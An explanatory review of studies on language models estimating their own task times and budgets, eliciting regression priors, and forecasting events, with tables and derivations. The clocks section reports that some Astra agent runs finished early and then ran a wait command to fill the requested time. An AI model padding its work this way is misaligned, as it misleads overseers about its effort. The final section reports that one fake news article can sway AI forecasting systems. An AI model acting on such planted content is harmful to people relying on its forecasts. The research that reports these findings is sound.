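Agreement was better in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. GPT-5 read summaries of work that staff had done with an AI assistant and estimated how long an engineer would have needed without one. Its answers were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by the staff, and most were longer. The correlation on a log scale was 0.83. This test was easier than Anthropic's because GPT-5 could see the finished code. Nobody measured how long the work would have taken without the assistant.

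### What the compression exponent measures

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, measure how strongly guesses bunch together with the compression exponent β, the slope of predicted against actual duration on logarithmic scales:

log(predicted) = α + β × log(actual) + error

When a job takes ten times longer, the model's guess is also ten times longer if the exponent β is 1, but only about 1.6 times longer (10^0.2) if β is 0.2. A model with a β of 1 can still be inaccurate, for example if it always predicts double the true time.

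A low exponent looks like a defect, but a perfectly rational guesser with little information would have one too. Let x be the logarithm of a job's true duration, and suppose x varies across jobs as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The job's description gives the guesser a noisy clue, s = x + noise, where the noise has variance τ². Bayes' theorem then gives the best guess of x as

μ + w(s − μ), where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

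The noise averages out over many jobs, so jobs with a true value of x get an average guess of μ + w(x − μ). The slope of the guesses against the truth is therefore w. It is 1 if the clue is perfect (τ² = 0) and 0 if the clue is worthless, in which case the guesser rightly answers μ every time.

A slope of 0.2 means that the noise has four times the variance of the durations themselves. Such a guesser underestimates a job ten times longer than usual by a factor of 6.3, and overestimates a job a tenth as long as usual by the same factor. The guesses are still calibrated. Of all the jobs guessed to take 90 minutes, for example, half take longer and half take less.

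The exponent therefore mainly measures how much information the guesser lacks. The calibration error is a prior centred on the wrong value, which makes guesses too long or too short on average. A rational guesser who knows μ has an average logarithmic error of zero, however weak the clues are.

The formula also predicts how compressed a rational guesser's estimates should be, because w equals the squared correlation between guesses and truth. A rational guesser with Claude's correlation of 0.46 on the software tasks would have a slope of 0.21, and one with the developers' correlation of 0.67 would have a slope of 0.45. Claude's general overestimate is evidence of bad judgement, but the compression that Anthropic observed is not, since Claude's estimates should be more compressed than the developers'.

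A model could also use its information badly and compress its guesses too much. To check for this, one can swap the axes and plot actual durations against predicted ones. A rational guesser's line then has a slope of 1, and a steeper line means the guesses vary too little.

### Chatbots timing their own answers

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as summarising a document, fixing a bug or writing a haiku, and asked how many seconds each would take. The models then did the tasks, and the commercial models took between 1 and 90 seconds per task. The table shows the median ratio of predicted to actual time and the correlation between the two on logarithmic scales.

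| Model | Median predicted ÷ actual | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.03 |

GPT-5 predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but its estimates were typically 6.11 times the actual time. A rational guesser with the same correlation would have a slope of 0.42 but a typical ratio of estimated to actual time near 1, so the factor of 6.11 is a location error. Dividing every estimate by 6.11 would remove it.

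GPT-5 could partly make this correction itself. After it estimated the durations of five tasks, the researcher told it how far off it had been on one of them, for instance that it had overestimated by a factor of 4.2. It overestimated by an average factor of 13.2 on the first five tasks and 2.3 on five new ones. Because the tasks differed, this only suggests that the feedback helped, and some individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

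The small open models' estimates barely tracked which tasks took longer. OLMo3-7B estimated 1.79 times the true time for easy tasks and 0.39 times the true time for very hard ones. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that the model relies on the task description instead of its processing speed, but any nearly constant guess would produce the same pattern.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on random pairs. He then picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. For example, writing a "hard" piece of caching code took 9.4 seconds, while a "medium" logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11 pairs. Garikaparthi concludes that it judges by apparent difficulty and has no real knowledge of its own timing.

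That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The random pairs show that harder tasks usually take longer, so a model that relies on this rule will fail on pairs chosen as exceptions to it. In four of the 11 pairs, the durations also differed by less than 8%. Random guessing would do as badly as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, but if all four tested models were guessing, there would be a one in eight chance that at least one did this badly. The other three got 5 or 6 of the 11 right. The test does show that GPT-5's sense of its own timing is not precise enough to override the rule.

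### Coding agents and the hour-and-a-half guess

An agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands and edit files, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Agents can work for hours, so a bad forecast matters more. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had two agents rebuild programs using only each compiled program and its documentation. Each agent first had to write down how many minutes it would need.

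| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average actual time | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Predictions within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Compression exponent | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both agents guessed around an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 looks well calibrated because its runs happened to take about that long. A line through its averages with a slope of 0.24 gives a guess of 68 minutes for a job that takes 17.5, nearly the same error as GPT-5.5's. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko likewise found that on Opus's runs of under 25 minutes, its overestimates matched GPT-5.5's on the same tasks. The agents gave similar guesses even though Opus worked five times as long, so they probably didn't know their own speeds.

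Their low exponents are harder to interpret. In a follow-up with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about thirty minutes regardless of the program, while Opus 5 had a median of 93 minutes. The length of a run therefore depends heavily on when the agent decides to stop, which is hard to predict from a description of the program. Giving the agents the documentation, or letting them try the program first, didn't consistently improve their forecasts, and it made Sol's forecasts longer.

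The main study used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from science questions to research projects. Each agent made a forecast in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit. The final column shows the typical error that would remain after dividing each agent's forecasts by its average overshoot. It is calculated from the published figures, assuming that the logarithmic errors follow a Gaussian.

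| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median actual time (minutes) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average overshoot | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Typical error factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Typical error factor without the overshoot | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

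The exponents are far higher than in the preliminary study. The models are newer, but the wider range of tasks would raise the exponent even if the models were no better at forecasting, because it is much easier to tell a quiz question from a research project than to tell two programming projects apart. If the clues stay equally noisy while the spread of log durations triples, a rational guesser's slope rises from 0.2 to 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69. An exponent from one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on another. Astra's 1.12 is above the maximum of 1 for a rational guesser, but its 95% interval, from 0.97 to 1.29, includes 1.

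Sol's forecasts are clearly too high on average, and correcting this would make them about as accurate as Fable's. Sol's logarithmic errors have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so ten past runs would be enough to estimate the overshoot to within a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for it would then cut Sol's typical error from a factor of 3.8 to roughly 2.7. A similar correction would barely help Fable and Astra, because nearly all of their error is scatter from task to task. Some of that scatter may be impossible to predict, since the same agent can take different amounts of time on the same task.

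These forecasts were all single numbers. A guess of 15 minutes doesn't show whether the model assigns any probability to two hours, so the studies measure errors in the centre of a model's implicit prior, but not in its width or shape.

### Do models quote human working times?

Garikaparthi attributes the overshoot to models learning how long tasks take people and applying those times to themselves. This would explain why models estimate minutes for jobs that take seconds, and why three agents with different speeds had the same median forecast.

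If this explanation is right, the overshoot should shrink when a model works more slowly. GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Its median overshoot fell from 7.78 times at the lowest setting to 3.78 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the longer running time, which happened to bring the model closer to human speed, rather than to better self-knowledge.

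When Qwen3-8B reasons first, it produces three to five times as many tokens, and its median ratio of predicted to actual time falls from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi concludes that the model doesn't account for its own reasoning. But its estimates must also have risen, by less than its running time did. If they had stayed the same while its running time grew three to five times, the ratio would have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26.

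In the most direct test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied who would do the task. In over 4,000 fresh sessions, they asked models how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish", a trivial rewording, changed the answers by only around 10%.

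These models therefore adjust for being faster than people when they estimate their own times, but it's unclear whether they adjust enough. Sol still overestimated its own times threefold in the main study. Its adjustment may have been too small, or its estimates for people may have been too long to begin with. Measured human times for the same tasks would distinguish between these explanations. They would also show whether a model's adjustment grows with the length of the task, as it should if agents save more time on long tasks than on short ones.

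### Clocks and logs

Even after finishing a job, the chatbots without a clock mostly gave wrong estimates of how long it had taken. GPT-4o estimated that its replies had taken 42 seconds when they had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds when its replies had taken 19.

Agents do better because their working records contain plenty of evidence about elapsed time, such as file dates and test run times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time, and still close when they had only the session record. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short science questions. Excluding those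 questions, the three agents' error factors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

The length of the record remains a clue to how long a task took. In one preliminary test, the number of visible events in a session correlated with its duration at 0.91 for Claude Code but only 0.52 for Codex. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models use this kind of clue. They gave six open models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. With no other information, the models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by picking the longer text. When timestamps showed that the shorter text had taken longer, the two smallest models were right only 27% and 48% of the time, while two reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time.

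A clock also lets an agent work for a set time, but this skill is separate from forecasting. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a given period, Astra's running time was typically within a factor of 1.18 of the request, even though its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9. Running times were also compressed. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times longer, Sol 5.0 times and Fable only 1.9 times (exponents of 0.90, 0.58 and 0.24). Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

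An agent that ends on time may not have worked the whole time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with a clear enough record, the agent appeared to finish its work early and then ran a command to wait until the period was over.

### When agents underestimate what they need

Budget forecasts err in the opposite direction. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, software problems and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent's complete run, then replayed it up to each step and asked the agent how much more it would need to finish. The budget was usually in tokens, but for the warehouse it was in dollars, weeks and storage space. The agent saw how much it had used so far and replied with a range or said the task was impossible.

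In all 20 combinations of model and task type, more of the agents' ranges for the remaining amount were too low than too high. The ranges contained the true amount at most about half the time, and in one combination they never did. Having a running total evidently isn't enough for an agent to estimate how much work is left.

The method could exaggerate the bias, because long runs have more steps and so supply more of the questions. If an agent doesn't revise its forecast enough as a run continues, those extra questions will mostly add underestimates. But Lin and colleagues also asked for a single number at the start of each run on two of the task types, and all five models still underestimated more often than they overestimated.

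The difference in units may be one reason for the conflict with the forecasts in minutes. People often write that a bug took them two days to fix, but almost never how many tokens it took, so the training text contains no large human figure that a model could reproduce. The warehouse case is evidence against this being the full explanation, since people write plenty about dollars and weeks.

Failed attempts are another possible reason. A forecast tends to describe a run in which the plan works, while an agent that gets stuck can go on much longer. The best model solved 56% of the box-pushing puzzles and the weakest 7%. In runs that eventually failed, agents that had used 60% of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Garikaparthi's small test of multi-step tasks, which measured time in seconds, shows the same effect. GPT-4o overestimated by factors of 11 and 15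 on two tasks that it finished within 12 seconds. On four tasks that it failed after about ten minutes, its forecasts ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 times the actual time.

An agent could therefore overestimate the jobs that go well and underestimate the ones that don't. A single correction, such as dividing every forecast by three, would make those underestimates worse. Training on one type of task doesn't remove the problem either. Lin and colleagues trained small models to forecast their budgets, but the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score on a different type of task.

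## Model-supplied priors in statistical analysis

Some statisticians now ask language models for priors for their analyses. The analysis is usually a regression, which estimates how features such as a house's floor area and age relate to an outcome such as its price. Each feature has a coefficient, the change in the outcome when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Data on thousands of sales would determine the coefficients almost completely, but data on only twenty would leave them very uncertain, and a good prior can reduce that uncertainty.

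### What a prior does with twenty data points

Suppose a coefficient's true value is 0.3, and its feature and the random variation in the outcome both have a standard deviation of 1. An estimate from n data points alone has a standard error of 1/√n, or 0.22 for n = 20. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ pulls that estimate towards the prior's mean, by the same rule as for a rational guess of a task's duration. The combined estimate gives the data a weight of w = τ² / (τ² + 1/n) and the prior's mean a weight of 1 − w.

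The table shows the result for twenty data points, averaged over many possible samples.

| Prior | Weight on the data (w) | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Vague (mean 0, SD 1) | 95% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Confident and nearly right (mean 0.4, SD 0.1) | 17% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Confident and wrong (mean −0.3, SD 0.1) | 17% | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Wrong but cautious (mean −0.3, SD 0.6) | 88% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

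The confident wrong prior more than doubles the error and usually gives the coefficient the wrong sign. Even with 100 data points, the error is three times what it would be using the data alone. The cautious prior has the same wrong centre but does no harm, because its standard deviation matches how far that centre is from the true value.

The general rule in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) is that a prior whose centre is wrong by δ beats using no prior at every sample size if δ² is at most 2τ². Otherwise, in this example, the prior helps only up to 1/(δ² − 2τ²) data points, which is about three for the confident wrong prior.

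### Imitating an interview with an expert

Statisticians traditionally get such priors by interviewing experts. This is slow, and *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) notes that the probabilities people state when asked may reflect very superficial thinking. Formal protocols are meant to prevent this. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator teaches the experts some probability, then guides their discussion. In one variant, the experts build a histogram by placing chips in bins.

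In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and several older or smaller models to imitate these interviews. They first asked a model to describe a suitable expert. They then told it to play that expert, sometimes following the Sheffield protocol, and to reply only with a distribution and its parameters.

The comparison priors came from six psychologists, whom other researchers had asked about typical small-to-medium effects in their fields. For differences between two groups, most models centred their priors on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, but GPT-4 centred its prior on about 0.5. For correlations, GPT-4 gave a symmetrical hump, while the other models gave "bathtub" curves with most of the probability at the two ends. Neither shape looked much like the experts' priors. Asking the models to play experts in different subfields made no noticeable difference.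 These comparisons were made by eye, and the psychologists' priors could also be wrong.

The researchers then measured confidence on 25 invented questions about proportions. The models answered with beta distributions, whose parameters α and β work like counts of successes and failures already seen, so the prior carries as much weight as α + β observations. GPT models consistently gave larger totals than Llama models, and Mistral 7B occasionally gave an α of 1,000 or more. A prior with α = 1,000 and β = 250 has a mean of 80%. If a survey of 100 people then finds 50%, the estimate falls only to 78%. Confidence varied more between models than between subjects, so it seems to depend more on the model than on how much anyone knows about the question.

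Selby and colleagues tested language models' priors for December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities against weather records. They counted how many days of real data a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the priors did. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum it could work with. The priors were slightly better for large cities. By the same arithmetic as for OpenEstimate, whose models were worth about five data points, a temperature estimate worth only two days of data is off by 0.7 standard deviations, or about 3°C if daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 4°C.

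In the workshop version of the paper, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues call these priors overconfident and inaccurate. The published scores show only that the priors are inaccurate, because each score is the squared error of a single prediction, which depends on the prior's centre and not on its width.

A small regression in the paper's appendix shows that a prior can change an estimated effect with little change in prediction error. The data were teachers' reports of job satisfaction. Replacing the software's default priors with GPT-4o's changed the prediction error only from 2.337 to 2.327, but it reduced the estimated effect of induction by 16% and narrowed its interval by 29%. Nobody knows the true effect, so the narrower interval could reflect real knowledge or false confidence.

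### A hundred wordings, one prior

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025; first published in 2024) prompts a language model for the same prior in many different ways. A language model rewrites each half of a two-part request ten times, which gives 100 combinations. Each combination produces a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The method mixes the 100 resulting Gaussians into one prior, which is wider where the answers disagree and can have several peaks or long tails.

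Their main test was to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in the home. It used private data, which no model could have memorised, from 371 days on which clinicians had established whether a person had an infection. Priors from all three models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, gave better accuracy than a vague prior at every sample size. With these priors, the regression reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled days, 220 days earlier in the study than with the vague prior.

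On four public medical datasets and one artificial one, at least one of the three models gave the best result at every sample size. Someone with a new problem wouldn't know in advance which model to choose, although Capstick and colleagues suggest a way to compare priors using the data already collected. When GPT-3.5 Turbo could add little useful information, as on heart disease, many of its answers were the vague prior, which did no harm.

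Capstick and colleagues also tested whether a model uses its stated prior when it makes predictions. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo random values for the features, asked it to predict the outcomes as a linear model would, and fitted a regression to its answers to recover the coefficients they implied. The distributions of these coefficients differed from the stated priors by 0.15 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They differed mainly in their centres, since the recovered coefficients were often close to zero. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has the knowledge but fails to apply it when predicting. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, and it predicted poorly even when the prompt contained the exact formula.

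### A comparison with stronger alternatives

A statistician can beat a vague prior without knowing anything about the subject. One way is to centre the prior for every coefficient on zero and estimate the prior's width from the data. Zou and Liu also compared language models' priors against this approach. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient.

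Four of their six benchmarks test predictions of a quantity. One uses real California house prices, and another uses artificial prices based on the same homes. The third is a public dataset on diabetes progression. The fourth is 1,434 home sales in New York City in May and June 2026, after the models' training ended. The table shows the average prediction error with 20 data points. The model's prior comes from Gemini for New York and from Claude for the rest.

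| Benchmark | Vague prior | Best prior centred on zero | Model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, artificial prices | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California, real prices | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

The models' priors beat the vague prior on all four, but they did much less well against stronger alternatives. On diabetes, a better width alone gave 95% of the improvement over the vague prior. AutoElicit used the same dataset and measured its gains mainly against a vague prior of fixed width, so some of those gains may also come from a better width. The models' priors did best on New York, where their error was 5.8% below that of the best alternative. That advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 data points and disappeared with 100.

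On real Californian home prices, the error with Claude's prior was 25% higher than with the best alternative, because of a few extreme homes. Among test homes within the range of the training data, Claude's prior gave the lowest error.

Zou and Liu then tested only Gemini on 18 more datasets, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 data points, Gemini's priors had a lower average error than the vague prior on 14 of the 18. Against the best prior centred on zero, they were clearly better on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and worse by more than 5% on four. Their error was 57% higher in the worst case, an artificial dataset about pollen whose description was unrelated to how its numbers were generated.

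The benefit comes from the names of the features. When Zou and Liu replaced them with labels like "feature_1", Claude returned the vague prior every time. When they attached the wrong descriptions to the New York data, Gemini's prior followed the descriptions, and the error rose to 10% above the vague prior's. In three problems based on physics and economics formulas that the prompt did not reveal, Gemini gave every relevant feature the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but it was less accurate about size. Across the main benchmarks, 98% of the models' means were multiples of 0.05, so they look more like rules of thumb than estimates.

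### Wrong centres and narrow widths

Much of the error in the centres comes from answering a slightly different question. A coefficient measures a feature's effect with the others held fixed, but the models tend to report how the feature relates to the outcome on its own. For two standardised features with a correlation of ρ and true coefficients b1 and b2, the second feature's relationship on its own is

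b2 + ρ × b1

Suppose floor area has a coefficient of 0.6, the number of rooms has no effect once floor area is known, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Homes with more rooms still sell for more, with a slope of 0.48. A language model that gives this slope as the coefficient for rooms is off by 0.48, since the true coefficient is 0. On the artificial Californian prices, this kind of mistake accounted for 97% of Gemini's squared error. Telling Gemini to hold the other features fixed, and giving it all the correlations, hardly helped.

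The stated widths did not predict these mistakes. Claude's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients for diabetes, but only four of ten on a benchmark about diagnosing breast cancer, where Gemini's contained one. With 20 data points, Claude's prior for breast cancer reduced the prediction penalty by 11.5% relative to the vague prior, and Gemini's increased it by 16%. Gemini's narrower widths probably caused much of that increase, although Zou and Liu attribute the difference between the models to the centres. Gemini's centres were only about 15% further from the truth overall than Claude's, but its median error, measured in its own stated standard deviations, was more than twice as large.

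The remedy is to keep the model's centre and let the data choose the width. When the features are uncorrelated, the formula is simple:

τ² = (average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's centres) − (squared standard error)

or zero if this is negative. If every centre were wrong by 0.6, as in the earlier example, the average squared gap would be about 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. Subtracting 0.05 leaves a standard deviation of 0.6, which turns the confident wrong prior into the cautious one. Like conformal adjustment, this corrects the width without requiring any explanation of the error.

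Zou and Liu used a benchmark with randomly drawn coefficients, where knowledge can't help, to test setting the prior's width from the data. Claude's prior raised the prediction penalty by 15% relative to the vague prior, but by only 3.7% when its width was set this way. On the pollen data, the same change cut the excess error from 57% to 1.9%. So the large harms occurred only when the prior had both a wrong centre and too narrow a width. On the three benchmarks where the models' centres helped, the models' own widths did only 0.5% to 2.5% better than widths set from the data.

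The audit can't show whether the models would choose the right shape of prior, because its prompt allowed only Gaussians. The shape matters because a Gaussian prior keeps the same weight however badly the data contradict it, whereas a mixture of a confident prior and a vague one shifts weight to the vague one when the data contradict the confident one. In the earlier example, suppose each prior starts with half the probability and the data estimate is 0.3. The data are 4.6 times as likely under the vague prior, so the confident prior's share falls to 18%, and the final estimate is 0.20 instead of the −0.20 given by the confident prior alone. A mixture of this kind was the safest option in the audit. On the 18 extra datasets, its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the model's own prior or the vague one, whichever did better.

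### Why twenty answers are worth about one

Averaging several answers is a natural way to improve a prior, but it removes only the errors that the answers don't share. If each of K answers has a typical error of s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Twenty answers would cut the error by 78% if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.95 they cut it by 2.4%. At that correlation, adding more answers could not raise the reduction above 2.5%.

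Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between repeated answers, 0.92 to 0.99 between different wordings, and 0.89 to 0.99 between Claude and Gemini. They calculated these correlations across the coefficients of each dataset, so the formula applies only roughly, but a direct test supports it. Averaging 20 of Gemini's answers left the distance from the true coefficients practically unchanged on the three benchmarks where they tried it. Averaging 60 answers to 20 different wordings, much as AutoElicit does, moved the prior's centre slightly closer to the true coefficients on the diabetes dataset and further away on the other two.

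A high correlation between models' errors doesn't always mean that the models hold the same false belief. Two models that answer zero for every coefficient have perfectly correlated errors, because each is wrong by exactly the true coefficient. Here, however, the models' answers also had correlations of about 0.9 or higher. On the Californian data, much of the shared error disappeared once Zou and Liu removed the confusion about holding other features fixed.

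It is dangerous to treat agreement among a model's answers as independent confirmation. Multiplying 20 priors, which is correct for independent sources, shrinks a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.045 but leaves their shared error in place. When Zou and Liu did this with Gemini's answers, the share of diabetes coefficients inside the 90% intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with twenty. On the artificial Californian prices, it fell from 42% to zero. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this problem because a mixture is never narrower than its component priors are on average.

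Adding members may help a panel of human experts more than a group of language models. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a panel of three experts on motor neurone disease who supplied priors for a trial. The experts listed their own strengths and weaknesses, and some tended to be strong where others were weak. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a second model is less likely to make up for the first one's weaknesses. A more accurate model can still help. On the artificial Californian prices, the newer Gemini 3 Flash had errors about 40% smaller than those of the other two models, though in nearly the same direction, with a correlation of 0.96.

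## What these errors cost in forecasts and advice

An error that is harmless in one decision can do serious harm in another. In the cocoa auction, for example, prices based on the single answers that models gave when asked repeatedly earned nearly all the possible profit when costs were low, but far less over a wider range of costs.

### A savings plan and a film bonus

Suppose lifespans follow a Gaussian with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, and a model's prior has the right mean but a standard deviation of only 8. The true chance of living past 95 is 10.6%, but the model's estimate is 0.6%. The model would still give the right answer to someone who only wanted to know the average lifespan.

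A 65-year-old who wants to limit the risk of outliving their savings to 5% needs enough money to last until age 103.6. The model's distribution puts that age at 88.6, and a plan based on it carries a 27% risk of the money running out.

More generally, let each year that someone lives beyond their savings cost q, and each year of unspent savings cost 1 − q. If they save up to an age z standard deviations above the mean, the average cost is

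σ × (φ(z) + z × (Φ(z) − q))

where σ is the true standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. As with the stock of H&M trousers, the best choice is the q quantile, where Φ(z) equals q. The table shows how much two errors add to that lowest cost, for a man about whom nothing else is known.

| Cost of a year without money, relative to a year of unspent savings | Best quantile | Standard deviation of 8 instead of 16 | Mean 8 years too low |
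|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 3 times | 75% | 6% | 14% |
| 19 times | 95% | 52% | 16% |
| 99 times | 99% | 171% | 19% |

The location error does about the same harm whatever the decision. The spread error does no harm if running out of money and having some left over are equally bad, but it does far more harm than the location error when running out is much worse.

Errors in a prior's shape can be just as hard to notice. For a film that has taken $40 million so far, a power-law prior and an Erlang prior can both give a median forecast of $60 million but different chances of passing $200 million. Under the Erlang prior, the chance of passing a given total halves with every further $20 million, so after eight halvings the chance of passing $200 million is 0.4%. Under the power law, the chance halves each time the total grows by 50%, so $200 million takes just under four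 halvings and the chance is 6.4%.

A cinema that books screens for the median outcome would make the same booking under either prior. But a studio that has promised an actor $5 million if the film passes $200 million faces an expected cost of about $320,000 under the power law and $20,000 under the Erlang prior. An investor who receives a share of the takings cares about the mean, which is $96 million under the power law and $69 million under the Erlang prior.

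### How good model forecasters have become

Language models' forecasting record looks surprisingly strong given these errors. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI systems ("bots") with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

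For a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20.03 points therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a lead of 0.26 means 0.3% less. Still, four of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every bot.

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), has produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leaders are mostly specialised systems, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. He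 is unsure how far this success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Most of this evidence comes from yes/no questions, which reveal little about the shape of a distribution. Forecasts on these questions are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. On whether the film will pass $60 million, both priors give 50% and score 0.25 whatever happens. Even on the $200 million question, if the power law is right, the Erlang forecast's score is higher by an average of only (0.064 − 0.004)², or 0.0036. Detecting the error that misprices the actor's bonus would take a very large number of such questions.

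Numeric questions are a better test, because forecasters on Metaculus submit a whole distribution for them. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots led the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes/no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 23.2 points on numeric questions.

This is a large improvement, but it rests on fewer than 30 numeric questions. An average score also doesn't show how often the truth fell in the far tails of the forecasts. Each question has a permitted range, and the website rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside it, so the worst numeric forecasts are never scored. Forecasts of distant dates, such as GPT-4's for superhuman AI, can't be scored yet.

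### Search, pooling and correction

A system can forecast well even if its model has poor priors, because it doesn't have to rely on them. Suppose the model's own estimate of a price is typically off by 30%, and a news report gives a figure that is typically off by 5%. If the errors are independent, the model's estimate should get less than 3% of the weight in the combined estimate. A serious error in the prior then hardly matters, provided that the system finds the report and weights it correctly.

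*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, each choosing its next query based on what it has already found. Each copy writes down its reasoning and a probability. A supervisor model then looks for points on which they disagree, runs further searches to settle them and gives a combined probability. Finally, a statistical formula adjusts that probability.

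Search contributed the most to the system's accuracy. In a live test on 64 open markets, the full system had a Brier score of 0.10. Without search, the score was about 3.6 times as high, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The sample is small, but in a live test no outcome can leak into the search results. Alur and colleagues found such leaks hard to prevent when they tested the system on past events.

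Search also improved numeric forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko compared the intervals models gave with only the question, with a short background text added, and with access to older news articles. Both kinds of help generally improved coverage and the interval score. Search helped weaker models most, such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. However, coverage was lower when models searched more, at about 86% with one search and 65% with five, probably because models search more when a question is hard.

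Pooling several runs reduces another source of error. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable, because a run may miss a key fact or start from the wrong base rate. A simple average of the runs was hard to beat. When a model read all the forecasts and merged them, the result was substantially less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The model improved on the average only when its task was to look up the facts on which the runs disagreed.

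A team's accuracy depends more on the quality of its forecasters than on their number. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots trailed by 0.26 points, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

Pooling also can't remove an error that all the runs share. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tests eight forecasting systems, including re-creations of the AIA Forecaster and a system from xAI, and finds that a single fake news article can change their forecasts. The damage depends partly on the pooling method. Suppose three of eight runs read a fake article and each raises its probability by 40 percentage points. The average rises by 15 points, while the median may hardly move. If all eight runs read the article, both rise by 40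 points.

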